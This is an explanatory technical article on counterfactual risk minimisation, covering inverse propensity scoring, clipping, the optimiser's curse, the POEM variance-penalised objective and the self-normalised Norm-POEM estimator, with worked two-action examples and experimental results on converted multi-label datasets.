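# Variance and Divergence Penalties in Counterfactual Risk Minimisation

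## Learning from logged decisions, and why the estimates mislead

Counterfactual risk minimisation (CRM) is a method for improving an automated decision rule using records of an earlier rule's decisions and their outcomes. A news site, for instance, may log who visited, which article it recommended and whether the visitor clicked. Its engineers can use the log to estimate how a different rule would have performed, without trying it on live visitors. The estimate becomes unreliable when the new rule favours articles that the old one rarely showed. CRM therefore adds a penalty for uncertainty to each rule's estimated loss and chooses the rule with the lowest total.

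*Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (Swaminathan and Joachims, 2015) gave the approach its name. Its penalty was a multiple of the estimate's standard error, while some later methods instead penalise how far the new rule departs from the old one. The need for either penalty isn't obvious, because the basic estimate is exactly right on average.

### What the log contains

The standard model of such a system is the contextual bandit. The system observes a context x (say, a visitor's reading history), takes one action a, and receives a loss δ(x, a). Losses run from -1 for a success to 0 for a failure, so lower is better. The system observes the loss only for the action it took, not for the alternatives. Researchers call this partial information "bandit feedback".

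A policy assigns a probability to every action in every context. The logging policy, π0, is the one that was running when the data came in; the new policy, π, is the one to be learned. Each record holds the context, the action, the loss and the propensity, which is the probability π0(a | x) with which the logging policy chose that action. The true loss of a policy is the average loss that would follow from running it:

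L(π) = E_x Σₐ π(a | x) δ(x, a)

Averaging the logged losses estimates L(π0), the loss of the logging policy, rather than the loss of a candidate policy. Swaminathan and Joachims describe the log as biased, because it over-represents the actions that π0 favoured, and incomplete, because it has no feedback for the others. The engineers could run each candidate on a share of live traffic, but that works only for a handful of candidates. They could also fit a regression model that predicts the loss of every action, but Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020) point out in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support* that real data often do not fit the form of the model, which causes a bias of unknown size.

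### Reweighting the records

Inverse propensity scoring (IPS) needs no model of the losses. Multiply and divide each term of the true loss by π0(a | x):

L(π) = E_x Σₐ π0(a | x) · [π(a | x) / π0(a | x)] · δ(x, a)

The sum is now an average over actions that π0 chooses, and π0 chose the actions in the log. The ratio in brackets is the importance weight, w. Replacing the expectation with an average over the n records gives the IPS estimate:

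L̂(π) = (1/n) Σᵢ wᵢ δᵢ

If π0 takes an action once in fifty decisions and π takes it every time, each record of that action counts fifty times, to make up for the forty-nine decisions in which π0 did something else. Each term wᵢδᵢ has expectation L(π), so the average of these terms is an unbiased estimate of L(π). *Optimal and Adaptive Off-policy Evaluation in Contextual Bandits* (2016) credits the estimator to Horvitz and Thompson, who published it in 1952.

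That argument depends on two unstated conditions. π0 must give positive probability to every action that π may take, since otherwise the derivation divides by zero, and π must be fixed before anyone looks at the log. A learning algorithm violates the second condition because it uses the log to choose π.

### Actions missing from the log

When π0 never takes an action that π does take, IPS loses that action's contribution altogether. Sachdeva and colleagues work out the resulting bias. In terms of losses it is

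E[L̂(π)] - L(π) = -E_x Σ π(a | x) δ(x, a), summing over the actions with π0(a | x) = 0.

IPS in effect scores every unsupported action as zero, and whether that is a good or bad score depends on the scale. If losses lie between -1 and 0, zero is the worst possible score, so a learner that minimises the IPS estimate avoids unsupported actions and may miss an excellent one. Zero is the best possible score when rewards lie between -1 and 0, so a learner that maximises the estimate favours actions about which it has no data.

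An example from the same paper uses the second scale. A good policy has a true reward of -0.1, and a bad one has a true reward of -0.7 and puts 60% of its probability on unsupported actions. Suppose each of those actions earns -1, so that together they contribute -0.6 to the bad policy's reward. IPS leaves out that contribution and scores both policies at -0.1, even with infinite data. The paper's general theorem gives a lower bound on the resulting loss in terms of support divergence, the average probability that a policy puts on unsupported actions. For some assignment of rewards, the policy that IPS selects falls short of the best one by at least the full range of the rewards times the largest support divergence among the candidates.

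A variance penalty cannot fix this. A policy that takes only unsupported actions has a weight of zero on every record, so its estimate and the sample variance of that estimate are both zero.

Sachdeva and colleagues compare three repairs:

- *Restrict the actions.* Set the probability of every unsupported action to zero and rescale the rest. This removes the bias, but the system must evaluate π0 at every future decision, and the best action may be among those it removes.
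- *Fill in the missing rewards.* Enter the worst possible reward for unsupported actions, or a regression model's prediction.
- *Restrict the policies.* Admit only policies whose support divergence stays below a limit κ.

The third repair requires only the logged propensities, not a list of every action that π0 never takes. The expected importance weight equals the probability that π assigns to supported actions, so one minus the average weight in the log estimates the support divergence.

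The team converted two labelled datasets, one of images (CIFAR-10) and one of credit-card fraud, into artificial logs and set every propensity below 0.01 to zero. Plain IPS got worse as more actions lost support, and much worse when the team shifted the rewards from between 0 and 1 to between -1 and 0. Restricting the actions also did poorly, but restricting the policies did well on both datasets. A doubly robust estimator, which combines IPS with a regression model, also did well on both until the team removed input features from the regression. Two converted datasets with five runs each are limited evidence for a general ranking, but the experiments do separate the effect of missing support from that of variance well. No positive propensity was below 0.01, so no weight could exceed 100, and variance therefore contributed little to the failures.

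### Why distance from π0 produces variance

An action that π0 takes once in ten thousand decisions satisfies the support condition, and IPS remains unbiased for a policy that always takes it. The estimate is close to useless all the same. The reason lies in the second moment of the weights. For a single context, with expectations over actions drawn from π0,

E[w] = Σₐ π0(a) · π(a)/π0(a) = Σₐ π(a) = 1

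E[w²] = Σₐ π0(a) · (π(a)/π0(a))² = Σₐ π(a)²/π0(a) = d2

The variance of the weights is therefore d2 - 1, where d2 is the second-order divergence. When there are many contexts, d2 is the average of the last sum over those contexts. It equals 1 when the two policies agree and grows as π moves probability onto actions that π0 rarely takes. If π always takes a single action, which π0 takes with probability p, then d2 is 1/p. The chi-square divergence is d2 - 1, and d2 is the exponential of the Rényi divergence of order 2.

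In *Learning Bounds for Importance Weighting*, Cortes, Mansour and Mohri (2010) proved the identity for a related problem, in which training and test examples come from different distributions. The identity also applies directly to policies. Since no squared loss exceeds 1, the variance of a single term wδ is at most d2, and the standard error of the IPS estimate is at most √(d2/n). But a policy far from π0 can still have a fairly steady estimate if the rare actions it favours almost always fail, because those records contribute zeros.

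Cortes and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the error. If the weights are bounded and the candidates include one whose loss has magnitude 1 everywhere, then with some fixed probability at least one candidate's estimate is off by √((d2 - 1)/4n) or more. That probability is only about one in a thousand in their proof, so the result is useful for establishing the rate but hardly useful for predicting the error.

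In their simulation, they trained a classifier on points from a mixture of bell curves narrower than those used in testing, and corrected for the difference with exact importance weights. When the training curves were 0.75 times as wide as the test curves, the classifier learned fairly quickly. At 0.3 times the width, its error was still near 50% after 5,000 training points. The second moment of the weights is finite here only when the ratio exceeds about 0.71, so it is finite in the first run and infinite in the second. In the second run, a few far-out points have enormous weights and effectively determine which classifier is chosen.

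### An example with two actions

The same thing can happen with one context and two actions. Suppose the logging policy picks A with probability 0.98 and B with probability 0.02. A's true success rate is 50% and B's is 30%, so A is better. The log has 100 decisions: 98 for A, of which 49 succeeded, and 2 for B, both of which succeeded. A success has loss -1 and a failure has loss 0.

Under "always B", every A record has weight 0 and each B record has weight 1/0.02 = 50. The two successes together contribute -100, and dividing by the 100 records gives -1.0, a perfect score. The table compares this with the alternatives.

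| Policy | Weight on A records | Weight on B records | IPS estimate | True loss | d2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 1.02 | 0 | -0.50 | -0.50 | 1.02 |
| π0 | 1 | 1 | -0.51 | -0.496 | 1 |
| Always B | 0 | 50 | -1.00 | -0.30 | 50 |

Plain IPS picks the worse action by a wide margin, and mixing the two actions does not help. For a policy that takes B with probability q, the estimated risk is -(0.5 + 0.5q) and the true risk is -(0.5 - 0.2q). Increasing q therefore improves the estimate but makes the policy worse, and an optimiser will keep increasing q until it reaches 1.

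The estimate for "always B" is nonetheless unbiased. In any log of 100 decisions, it equals -0.5 times the number of successful B records. Over many such logs, it would be 0 about 55% of the time, -0.5 about 33%, and -1.0 or lower about 12%. Its average would be the true value, -0.3, which no single log can produce.

### Clipping

The usual first fix is clipping, which replaces each weight w with the smaller of w and a constant M so that no single record can dominate the estimate. With M = 10 in the example, "always B" scores 2 × 10 × (-1)/100 = -0.2 and "always A" still scores -0.5, so the comparison correctly favours A.

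However, A would win even if B really succeeded nine times in ten. The clipped estimate for "always B" would then average 0.02 × 10 × (-0.9) = -0.18, still far behind A, and no amount of further data would change the ranking. Clipping reduces variance but adds bias. Because losses are never positive, shrinking a weight can only move the estimate towards 0, so on average clipping can make a policy look worse than it is but never better.

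The result then depends on M, which Swaminathan and Joachims recommend choosing on validation data. As a rule of thumb, they suggest the largest propensity divided by the smallest. In the example that ratio is 49, which leaves "always B" at -0.98 and so does not fix the problem. Too small an M also fails, because once it clips every weight, every policy receives the same estimate. When Cortes and colleagues tried capping in their simulation, it made no difference until they capped the largest 1% of the weights, and then performance got worse. They expected capping to help less when the large weights are correct than when they are artefacts of estimation, and with logged propensities the weights usually are correct.

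Even a well-chosen M leaves some policies with much noisier estimates than others. This is a problem because the engineers want to choose among many policies, though it would be tolerable if they only wanted to evaluate one.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) showed in *The Optimizer's Curse* that when people estimate the value of several options and choose the one with the best estimate, its true value is on average lower than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. This happens because an option can rank first either because it is good or because its estimate happens to be too high. Suppose three options all have a true value of zero, and their estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85. With thirty options, it averages about 2.

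When policies are ranked by estimated loss, the one with the lowest estimate is chosen, which favours errors that make a loss look lower than it is. Faury, Tanielian and colleagues (2019) connected the curse to this setting in *Distributionally Robust Counterfactual Risk Minimization*. They observe that even for a single policy fixed in advance, the estimate understates the loss about half the time once the log is large, so it cannot guarantee performance. Searching for the policy with the lowest estimate worsens the problem. *Offline Policy Optimization with Eligible Actions* (2022) notes that although IPS is unbiased for a given policy, optimisation can still exploit the errors of a finite sample and the gaps in its coverage.

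When some estimates are noisier than others, the curse biases selection toward policies with noisier estimates. In the two-action example, the estimate for "always B" has a standard deviation of about 0.39 across logs, against 0.05 for "always A", so a large overestimate is far more likely for "always B". Plain IPS would rank B above A in more than a quarter of logs of 100 decisions, although B is clearly worse. A learner with thousands of candidate policies will usually find some that score well because they choose rare actions which happened to succeed in the log, and those are the policies with the largest d2.

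Smith and Winkler's remedy was Bayesian. They shrank each estimate towards a prior expectation before comparing. CRM leaves the estimates alone and penalises the uncertain ones. This is a form of pessimism, which means choosing the policy with the best guaranteed performance instead of the best estimated performance. Aouali (2026), in *On-Policy and Off-Policy Learning for Large Action Spaces*, also says that taking the maximum amplifies estimation errors. But he finds that with very many actions, objectives built on IPS have flat regions and local optima where gradient methods get stuck. In his experiments, on datasets with up to a million actions, simpler objectives that do not estimate a policy's value did better. This suggests that a better penalty would solve only part of the problem at that scale.

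### The known-safe policy

A pessimistic method needs a policy to fall back on when the log cannot support a change. A policy is *known-safe* if people have observed its behaviour in use and accepted it. The logging policy is usually the known-safe fallback, since its operators have already run it and kept it. Research on safe exploration treats it similarly. *Safe Exploration for Optimizing Contextual Bandits* (2020), for example, calls it the "baseline policy".

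The logging policy, π0, also has the most direct estimate available. Its weights are all 1, so its estimated loss is the plain average of the observed losses, -0.51 in the example. It may still be a poor policy that its operators accepted because they had nothing better. A policy close to π0 has weights near 1 and so a fairly steady estimate, but nobody has run it yet.

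## POEM: adding the variance of the estimate to the objective

The weights and recorded losses in the log are enough to compute a standard error for the IPS estimate of any policy. In the two-action example, the standard error is about 0.70 for "always B" and 0.05 for π0, so the estimate is much less reliable for "always B", the policy that plain IPS prefers. In 2015, Swaminathan and Joachims used this information in a learning algorithm called POEM (Policy Optimizer for Exponential Models). POEM minimises the clipped IPS estimate plus a multiple of the estimate's standard error. The form of this penalty comes from a confidence bound that statisticians had developed for ordinary prediction problems.

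### Confidence bounds that use the sample variance

Hoeffding's inequality bounds the true average loss of a fixed predictor using its losses on n independent cases. If losses lie between 0 and 1, the true average is at most the observed average plus a margin of √(ln(1/γ)/2n), with probability 1 - γ. This margin is the same however much the predictor's losses vary. Bennett's inequality gives a smaller margin to predictors whose losses vary less, but it requires the true variance, which nobody can observe.

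Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, replaced the true variance with the sample variance V̂. With probability at least 1 - γ,

true mean ≤ sample mean + √(2 V̂ ln(2/γ) / n) + 7 ln(2/γ) / (3(n - 1))

With 10,000 observations and 95% confidence, Hoeffding's margin is 0.012 for every predictor. The new margin is about 0.0009 when the sample variance is zero and 0.014 when the variance is at its maximum. So it is slightly wider than Hoeffding's for predictors with high variance and much narrower for those with low variance.

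They also extended the bound to hold for a whole class of predictors, with larger constants, and proposed sample variance penalisation, which chooses the predictor with the lowest observed loss plus λ√(V̂/n). To show why it might help, they compared a predictor that always has loss 1/2 with one whose loss is a coin flip averaging slightly more. Minimising observed loss alone picks the second predictor whenever its sample average falls below 1/2, and the resulting excess loss cannot shrink faster than 1/√n. With a suitable λ, the excess loss under sample variance penalisation shrinks like 1/n.

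Their simulation had 500 candidates and samples of 10 to 500 cases. Averaged over 10,000 random problems, the penalised rule with λ = 2.5 consistently beat plain minimisation, but the gain was small compared with the best candidates' loss of about 1/4. They also pointed out that the rule does worse than plain minimisation when the better predictors have the larger variances. They called this situation "somewhat unnatural", but it is natural in learning from logs. If π0 is poor, the best policy may well favour actions that π0 rarely took, which gives its estimate a high variance.

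### The bound for policies

Write uᵢ = δᵢ min(M, wᵢ) for the contribution of record i to the clipped IPS estimate, L̂_M(π) for the average of these contributions and V̂(π) for their sample variance. Theorem 1 of Swaminathan and Joachims requires at least 16 records. With probability at least 1 - γ, it holds for every policy in the chosen class at the same time that

L(π) ≤ L̂_M(π) + √(18 V̂(π) Q / n) + 15 M Q / (n - 1), where Q = ln(10 N / γ)

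The first term is the estimated loss. The second is the standard error √(V̂/n) multiplied by √(18Q), and is the only part of the margin that differs between policies. The third allows for what the sample variance may have missed, such as a rare record with a very large weight that is missing from this log. It grows with M because M caps how much such a record could contribute.

Q accounts for searching over a class of policies. N is a covering number, the number of policies needed so that every policy in the class is within 1/n of one of them on any 2n records, after rescaling the contributions to lie between 0 and 1. Q grows slowly with N because it depends on the logarithm of N. At 95% confidence, Q is 5.3 for a single policy and at most 12.2 for a thousand.

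The proof rescales the uᵢ so that the bound of Maurer and Pontil applies. When losses lie in [-1, 0], each uᵢ lies between -M and 0, so 1 + uᵢ/M lies between 0 and 1. Multiplying through by M returns the result to the original units. This bounds the expected value of the clipped estimate, and also the true loss, because clipping never makes a policy look better on average. *Batch Learning from Logged Bandit Feedback through Counterfactual Risk Minimization* (2015), the longer version of the paper, gives the full argument.

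The third term is the same for every policy, so it has no influence on which policy has the lowest bound. Dropping it and writing λ for √(18Q) leaves the CRM objective:

minimise L̂_M(π) + λ √(V̂(π) / n)

With λ = 0 this is clipped IPS.

### What the guarantee covers

The bound holds for all policies simultaneously, so it survives the optimiser's curse. A learner may search the class as aggressively as it likes, and the policy it ends up with still satisfies the inequality. But the inequality is an upper limit on that policy's loss. It does not promise that the policy beats π0, nor that it comes close to the best one in the class. (Regret bounds address that second question.)

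The constants also make the bound loose when the log is small. In the two-action example, with n = 100, M = 50 and a single candidate policy, the third term alone is about 40, although no loss can exceed 0. Reducing that term to 0.1 would take roughly 40,000 records.

In practice, λ is tuned rather than set to √(18Q). Swaminathan and Joachims train policies with several values of λ and keep the policy with the lowest IPS estimate on held-out records. Sakhi, Alquier and Chopin (2022) criticise this approach in *PAC-Bayesian Offline Contextual Bandits With Guarantees*. They argue that λ has to be tuned because Q cannot be computed even for simple classes of policies. With a tuned λ, the objective is no longer guaranteed to lie above the true loss, so minimising it can produce a policy worse than π0. Tuning also relies on the IPS estimator, whose unreliability motivated the penalty, and the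 held-out records cannot be used for training.

The last two complaints need qualifying. Validation compares a few values of λ, whereas training compares an enormous number of policies, so the optimiser's curse is milder in validation. Applying the single-policy bound to clipped estimates from records not used in training or tuning can also give a guarantee for the final policy. But the original guarantee is still lost, and larger policy classes make it harder to restore. *PAC-Bayes Bounds for Bandit Problems* (2022), a survey with experiments, describes the covering-number bound as likely to be vacuous for the neural-network policies in its tests.

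### The two-action example with a penalty

In the log where both B records were successes, at λ = 1, "always B" scores -1.00 + 0.70 = -0.30 and π0 scores -0.51 + 0.05 = -0.46, so the penalty reverses their order. The best policy is a mixture that takes B about 8.4% of the time. The table gives the best mixture for several values of λ.

| λ | Probability of B | Estimated loss | Standard error | True loss |
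|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | -1.00 | 0.70 | -0.30 |
| 0.5 | 100% | -1.00 | 0.70 | -0.30 |
| 0.75 | 20% | -0.60 | 0.14 | -0.46 |
| 1 | 8.4% | -0.54 | 0.07 | -0.48 |
| 2 | 4.1% | -0.52 | 0.05 | -0.49 |
| 10 | 2.0% | -0.51 | 0.05 | -0.50 |

The penalty prevents a much worse result, but at λ = 1 the chosen policy is still slightly worse than π0, whose true loss is -0.496, because two lucky successes have raised the probability of a worse action from 2% to 8.4%. The result is also sensitive to λ between about 0.70 and 1, where most of the change happens. Smaller values have no effect.

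Unlike the bias from clipping, the penalty shrinks as the log grows. Suppose B's true success rate is 90%, and the log has 10,000 records in typical proportions. With clipping at M = 10, A would still rank first. Without that clipping and with λ = 1, "always B" scores about -0.83 against -0.49 for "always A", and no mixture of the two does better than "always B".

### Why losses must lie between -1 and 0

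In ordinary supervised learning, adding a constant to every loss does not change the ranking of predictors, because every predictor's average loss rises by the same amount. In an IPS estimate, the constant is multiplied by the average weight, which differs between policies on any finite log, so adding it changes the variance and can change the ranking of policies.

If successes in the two-action log are coded as 0 and failures as 1, as most programmers would write a loss, both B records have a loss of 0. Every A record has weight zero under "always B", so all 100 contributions are 0. The estimated loss is therefore 0, the lowest possible value, and the standard error falls from 0.70 to 0. The true loss of "always B" on this scale is 0.7, but no value of λ can correct the ranking.

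Swaminathan and Joachims scale the losses by assuming the worst case for actions with no records. If the largest possible loss is Δ and the smallest is ∇, they replace δ with (δ - Δ)/(Δ - ∇), which puts every loss between -1 and 0. An action with no records then contributes 0, the worst value on the scale, and the objective approximates an upper bound on the true loss. With non-negative losses it would approximate a lower bound, and minimising a lower bound favours the actions with the fewest records. They call the worst-case assumption "very conservative" and expect that it could be relaxed with knowledge of how losses behave.

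The shift also limits the harm from errors in the sample variance. When a log contains no successful B record, the computed standard error for "always B" is 0, which is far too low. But on the shifted scale the estimated loss in such a log is also 0, so "always B" cannot be selected.

### Policies that avoid the log

The variance penalty has a weakness that the shift does not remove. If a policy gives probability zero to the logged action in every recorded context, its estimated loss and sample variance are both zero, as they are for a policy that takes only unsupported actions. Its objective is therefore 0 for every λ. Its sample variance is the lowest possible, even though the policy may be as far from π0 as a policy can be. The variance term therefore does not measure dissimilarity, though it often has the effect described in *Safe, Efficient, and Robust Reinforcement Learning for Ranking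 and Diffusion Models* (2025), which says that it "minimizes the dissimilarity between the two policies". London and Sandler (2018) note in a footnote to *Bayesian Counterfactual Risk Minimization* that a policy could also reach zero variance by avoiding the logged actions, but it would then earn no reward.

For moderate λ, the learner still prefers actions that appear in the log, because some policies have a negative objective, which is better than the 0 it would get by avoiding those actions. This can fail when λ is larger. Suppose the example has a third action C, which π0 takes once in a thousand decisions, so that about 90% of logs of 100 decisions don't contain it. With such a log, moving a share c of a policy's probability to C, taken proportionally from A and B, multiplies the estimated loss, the standard error and therefore the whole objective by 1 - c. This makes a negative objective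 worse. A positive objective improves, and the learner keeps moving probability until it always takes C, rather than stopping at an intermediate share.

In the example, the switch happens at λ = 0.51/0.0502, or about 10.15. Above that value, every mixture of A and B, including π0, has a positive objective, and the policy that minimises the objective is one about which there is no evidence. π0 determines the critical value because it weights all successes equally, and when losses are only 0 or -1, no policy has a larger ratio, in absolute value, of estimated loss to standard error. Swaminathan and Joachims recommend keeping λ small enough that the objective at π0 is negative, which is exactly the right limit here.

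The limit grows with √n, so it is high when the log is large. When the log is small, the limit can fall below the theorem's coefficient, √(18Q). At 95% confidence and with N = 1,000, that coefficient is 14.8, which would already reward avoidance in the example. A policy also has more ways to avoid the log when there are very many actions, because almost every action in a given context is missing from the log, though a restricted class of policies may be unable to exploit them all.

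### The algorithm

POEM learns a softmax policy. Each context and action have a list of features φ(x, a), and the policy has a list of parameters θ:

π_θ(a | x) = exp(θ · φ(x, a)) / Z(x)

Z(x) is the sum of the numerators over all actions, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the experiments, an action is a set of labels for a document or image. With 22 possible labels there are over four million sets, but with the paper's features, Z(x) factorises into one simple term per label. The computation needed for Z(x) therefore grows with the number of labels rather than the number of sets.

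The obvious way to train on a large log is stochastic gradient descent, which updates θ after looking at a small batch of records. It works when the objective is a sum over records, because the gradient of a batch is then an unbiased estimate of the full gradient. The square root of the variance is not such a sum. Its gradient is

∇√V̂ = Σᵢ (uᵢ - ū) ∇uᵢ / ((n - 1) √V̂)

where ū is the average contribution. Each record's share depends on ū and √V̂, and both depend on the whole log. Computing the standard deviation of each batch instead would not solve the problem, because the average of those batch values is not the standard deviation of the full log.

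Swaminathan and Joachims get round this with an upper bound that is a sum. Let θ₀ be the current parameters, with average ū₀ and sample variance V̂₀. The square root is a concave function, so it lies below its tangent:

√V̂ ≤ √V̂₀/2 + V̂/(2√V̂₀)

The variance on the right still contains -ū², which is concave as well and so satisfies -ū² ≤ ū₀² - 2ū₀ū. Substituting gives

√V̂ ≤ A Σᵢ uᵢ + B Σᵢ uᵢ² + C

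with A = -ū₀/((n - 1)√V̂₀), B = 1/(2(n - 1)√V̂₀) and C a constant. The two sides are equal at θ₀, so lowering the right-hand version of the objective from there must lower the true objective too. Optimisation researchers call this majorisation-minimisation.

One round of training (an epoch) goes as follows:

1. Pass through the whole log with the current θ, and compute A and B.
2. Shuffle the log and go through it in batches of 100, with A and B held fixed. Each record pushes θ against the direction ∇uᵢ (1 + λ√n (A + 2B uᵢ)).
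3. Return to step 1, and stop when the gradient is close to zero or when the average loss on incoming batches stops improving.

In the multiplier from step 2, A + 2Buᵢ equals (uᵢ - ū₀)/((n - 1)√V̂₀) at θ₀, so a success with a large weight affects the parameters less because its contribution is far below average. In the two-action example, at the best mixture for λ = 1, each success of action B counts for 47% of what it would under plain IPS, and each success of action A for 94%.

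The bound is close only near θ₀, so each epoch must recompute it. The bound computed at π0 gives a standard deviation of 49.7 for the contributions for "always B", when the correct value is 7.0. If a learner starts at π0 and minimises the bound exactly in each round, the probability of B goes from 2% to 6.4%, then 7.5%, then 8.0%, and approaches 8.4%. On real problems the objective has several local minima even at λ = 0, and the procedure finds one of them. POEM starts with all parameters at zero, which gives a uniformly random policy, so the propensities are the algorithm's only link to π0.

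The extra pass in step 1 adds computation to every epoch, and later work penalised a divergence instead, partly to avoid this.

### Experiments on converted datasets

A new policy's true quality cannot be measured from a real log, so Swaminathan and Joachims made logs from datasets in which every example already has its correct set of labels. They trained a conditional random field, which here amounts to one logistic regression per label, on 5% of the examples and used it as π0. They went through the training set four times, drawing a set of labels from π0 for each example and recording its propensity and its Hamming loss, which is the number of wrong labels. The learner saw how many labels were wrong but not which ones.

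They used four standard datasets: Scene (6 labels, 1,211 training examples), Yeast (14 labels, 1,500 examples), TMC (22 labels, 21,519 examples) and LYRL (4 labels, 23,149 examples). They held out a quarter of each log for validation. They set M to the ratio of the 90th to the 10th percentile of the logged propensities and found that any reasonably large constant worked about as well. In the table, "batch" methods use L-BFGS, a standard optimiser that processes the whole log at every step, while "stochastic" methods use small batches. The last column shows results for a conditional random field trained on the complete labels. All figures are test Hamming losses averaged over ten runs, each with a new π0 and a new log.

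| Dataset | π0 | IPS, batch | POEM, batch | IPS, stochastic | POEM, stochastic | Full labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scene | 1.543 | 1.193 | 1.168 | 1.519 | 1.143 | 0.659 |
| Yeast | 5.547 | 4.635 | 4.480 | 4.614 | 4.517 | 2.822 |
| TMC | 3.445 | 2.808 | 2.197 | 3.023 | 2.522 | 1.189 |
| LYRL | 1.463 | 0.921 | 0.918 | 1.118 | 0.996 | 0.222 |

POEM beat the matching version of IPS in all eight comparisons, and every difference was significant at the 5% level in a one-tailed paired t-test over ten runs. The size of the improvement varied widely. With the batch optimiser, the penalty cut the loss on TMC by 22%, from 2.808 to 2.197, but on LYRL the loss fell only from 0.921 to 0.918, which may be too small a difference to matter in practice. On Scene, Yeast and LYRL, clipped IPS alone achieved most of the improvement over π0.

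The choice of optimiser also affects the stochastic results, which look more favourable to the penalty. On Scene, stochastic IPS scored 1.519, barely better than π0, whereas batch IPS reached 1.193. So most of the penalty's apparent gain, from 1.519 to 1.143, may have arisen because that IPS run trained poorly, a problem that batch optimisation also fixed.

The upper bound made training much faster but reduced accuracy on three of the four datasets. On TMC, one validation run took 276 seconds with stochastic POEM and 950 with the batch version; on Yeast, the times were 5 and 94 seconds. Stochastic IPS was faster still, at 49 seconds on TMC and 3 on Yeast.

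Always choosing the policy's most probable set of labels, instead of sampling one, lowered the loss further on three datasets (from 4.517 to 4.065 on Yeast) and left it unchanged on Scene. This deterministic rule is a different policy, usually further from π0, and the bound for the trained policy does not cover it. The experimenters needed the full labels to see that it was better.

The team also tested POEM on different logs. On Yeast, POEM's loss fell as they enlarged the log by repeating the passes through the training set up to 256 times. When they trained π0 on anything from 1% to 100% of the Yeast examples, POEM always found a policy at least as good as π0. On LYRL, they made π0 gradually less random by multiplying its parameters by constants increasing from 0.5 to 32. POEM improved on π0 as long as some randomness remained, generally by more when π0 was more random. Once π0 was almost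 deterministic, POEM did no better than π0's most probable choices.

The robustness in that last test seems to come from the shifted losses rather than from the variance penalty, though Swaminathan and Joachims take the result as a sign that the CRM principle is robust. When π0 is deterministic, every propensity is 1 and each contribution is π(a | x) δ. With losses in [-1, 0], the estimate is lowest when the new policy copies every logged action that had any success, and plain IPS on the same scale would also copy those actions.

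### A pilot on real data, and a later failure

The longer paper adds a small experiment at Bloomberg, the financial data company. Bloomberg's system had to choose the best answer to a query from a pool of candidates, or decline to answer, and users responded with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Swaminathan and Joachims trained on about 4,000 logged answers. Using IPS on a test set of around 500 records, they estimated that POEM improved the feedback by over 30% compared with the existing system, and that the same method without the penalty made it 3.5% worse. They did not confirm these estimates with a live trial. IPS is unbiased on records not used in training, but with so few records its standard error could be considerable, and the paper does not report it.

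London and Sandler tested POEM again in 2018 on two image datasets, training π0 on 1,000 labelled images and choosing λ by cross-validation. They measured the probability of choosing the correct label. On Fashion-MNIST, which has 10 classes, POEM scored 0.806, compared with 0.778 for IPS with an ordinary penalty on large parameters and 0.512 for π0. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes and several times as many features, POEM scored 0.334, below both IPS (0.348) and π0 (0.377).

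Adding the ordinary parameter penalty to POEM raised its CIFAR-100 score only to 0.349. London and Sandler suggest that the larger number of actions and features made the problem harder, and note that π0 had the advantage of full labels for its 1,000 images. But POEM had records of π0's decisions and their propensities, and still produced a worse policy than π0. Its objective has no term that would have prevented this, because a policy can have a low estimated loss and a low sample variance while being far from π0.

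## Two revisions of POEM: self-normalised weights and worst-case reweighting

Two lines of work changed how POEM computes its objective, without adding a term for distance from π0. One divides the IPS estimate by the average importance weight. The other replaces the penalised estimate with the worst average loss that a modest reweighting of the records can produce.

### Propensity overfitting

The importance weights of any policy average 1 in expectation if π0 supports its actions. On a finite log, the average can be far from 1, and a flexible learner can influence it. Later in 2015, Swaminathan and Joachims, in *The Self-Normalized Estimator for Counterfactual Learning*, called the result propensity overfitting, in which the learner lowers its estimated loss by controlling the sum of the weights instead of choosing better actions. Unlike ordinary overfitting, which follows chance patterns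 in the losses, propensity overfitting can happen even if every loss in the log is the same.

A scaled-down version of their example has ten contexts and ten actions, with one correct action in each context. π0 chooses actions uniformly at random, so every propensity is 0.1. The log has one record for each context, and only one of the ten logged actions was correct. The table gives the IPS estimates for three policies when the loss is -2 for a correct action and -1 for a wrong one, and after adding 1 or 2 to every loss.

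| Policy | Average weight | IPS, losses -2 and -1 | IPS, losses -1 and 0 | IPS, losses 0 and 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always correct | 1 | -2 | -1 | 0 |
| Copies every logged action | 10 | -11 | -1 | 9 |
| Always wrong, never repeats a logged action | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Since IPS multiplies an added constant by the average weight, the estimate for the copying policy changes by 10 at each step, the estimate for the correct policy by 1, and the estimate for the avoiding policy not at all. On the first scale, IPS ranks the copying policy first by a wide margin, although it is right in only one context out of ten. On the last scale, the avoiding policy ties with the correct one, although it is always wrong.

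On the middle scale, which POEM uses, the copying policy still ties with the correct policy. The variance penalty cannot distinguish them, because both policies have one contribution of -10 and nine of 0.

### The self-normalised estimator and Norm-POEM

Swaminathan and Joachims replaced the IPS estimate with a ratio that statisticians had used since the 1950s:

L̂_SN(π) = Σᵢ wᵢδᵢ / Σᵢ wᵢ

This is a weighted average of the observed losses, so it cannot fall outside their range. Adding c to every loss adds c to every policy's estimate and leaves their ranking unchanged. On the middle scale above, the copying policy now scores -0.1, its true loss, and the correct policy scores -1. The avoiding policy has no estimate because its weights sum to zero. The ratio is slightly biased on a finite log, but for any fixed policy it converges to the true loss as the log grows.

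The usual variance formula does not apply to a ratio. Subtracting the true loss L from the estimate gives

L̂_SN - L = Σᵢ wᵢ(δᵢ - L) / Σᵢ wᵢ

The denominator is close to n in a large log, so most of the error comes from the numerator, which is a sum of independent terms with mean zero. Estimating the variance of that sum, with L̂_SN in place of L, gives the approximation

SE² = Σᵢ wᵢ²(δᵢ - L̂_SN)² / (Σᵢ wᵢ)²

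Norm-POEM minimises L̂_SN + λ SE over the same softmax policies as POEM and clips the weights to keep the variance finite. Swaminathan and Joachims compared the two under POEM's test protocol, using the L-BFGS optimiser for both. The table shows test Hamming losses averaged over ten runs. Norm-IPS minimises L̂_SN without the variance penalty.

| Dataset | π0 | POEM | Norm-IPS | Norm-POEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
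| Scene | 1.511 | 1.200 | 1.072 | 1.045 |
| Yeast | 5.577 | 4.520 | 3.905 | 3.876 |
| TMC | 3.442 | 2.152 | 3.609 | 2.072 |
| LYRL | 1.459 | 0.914 | 0.806 | 0.799 |

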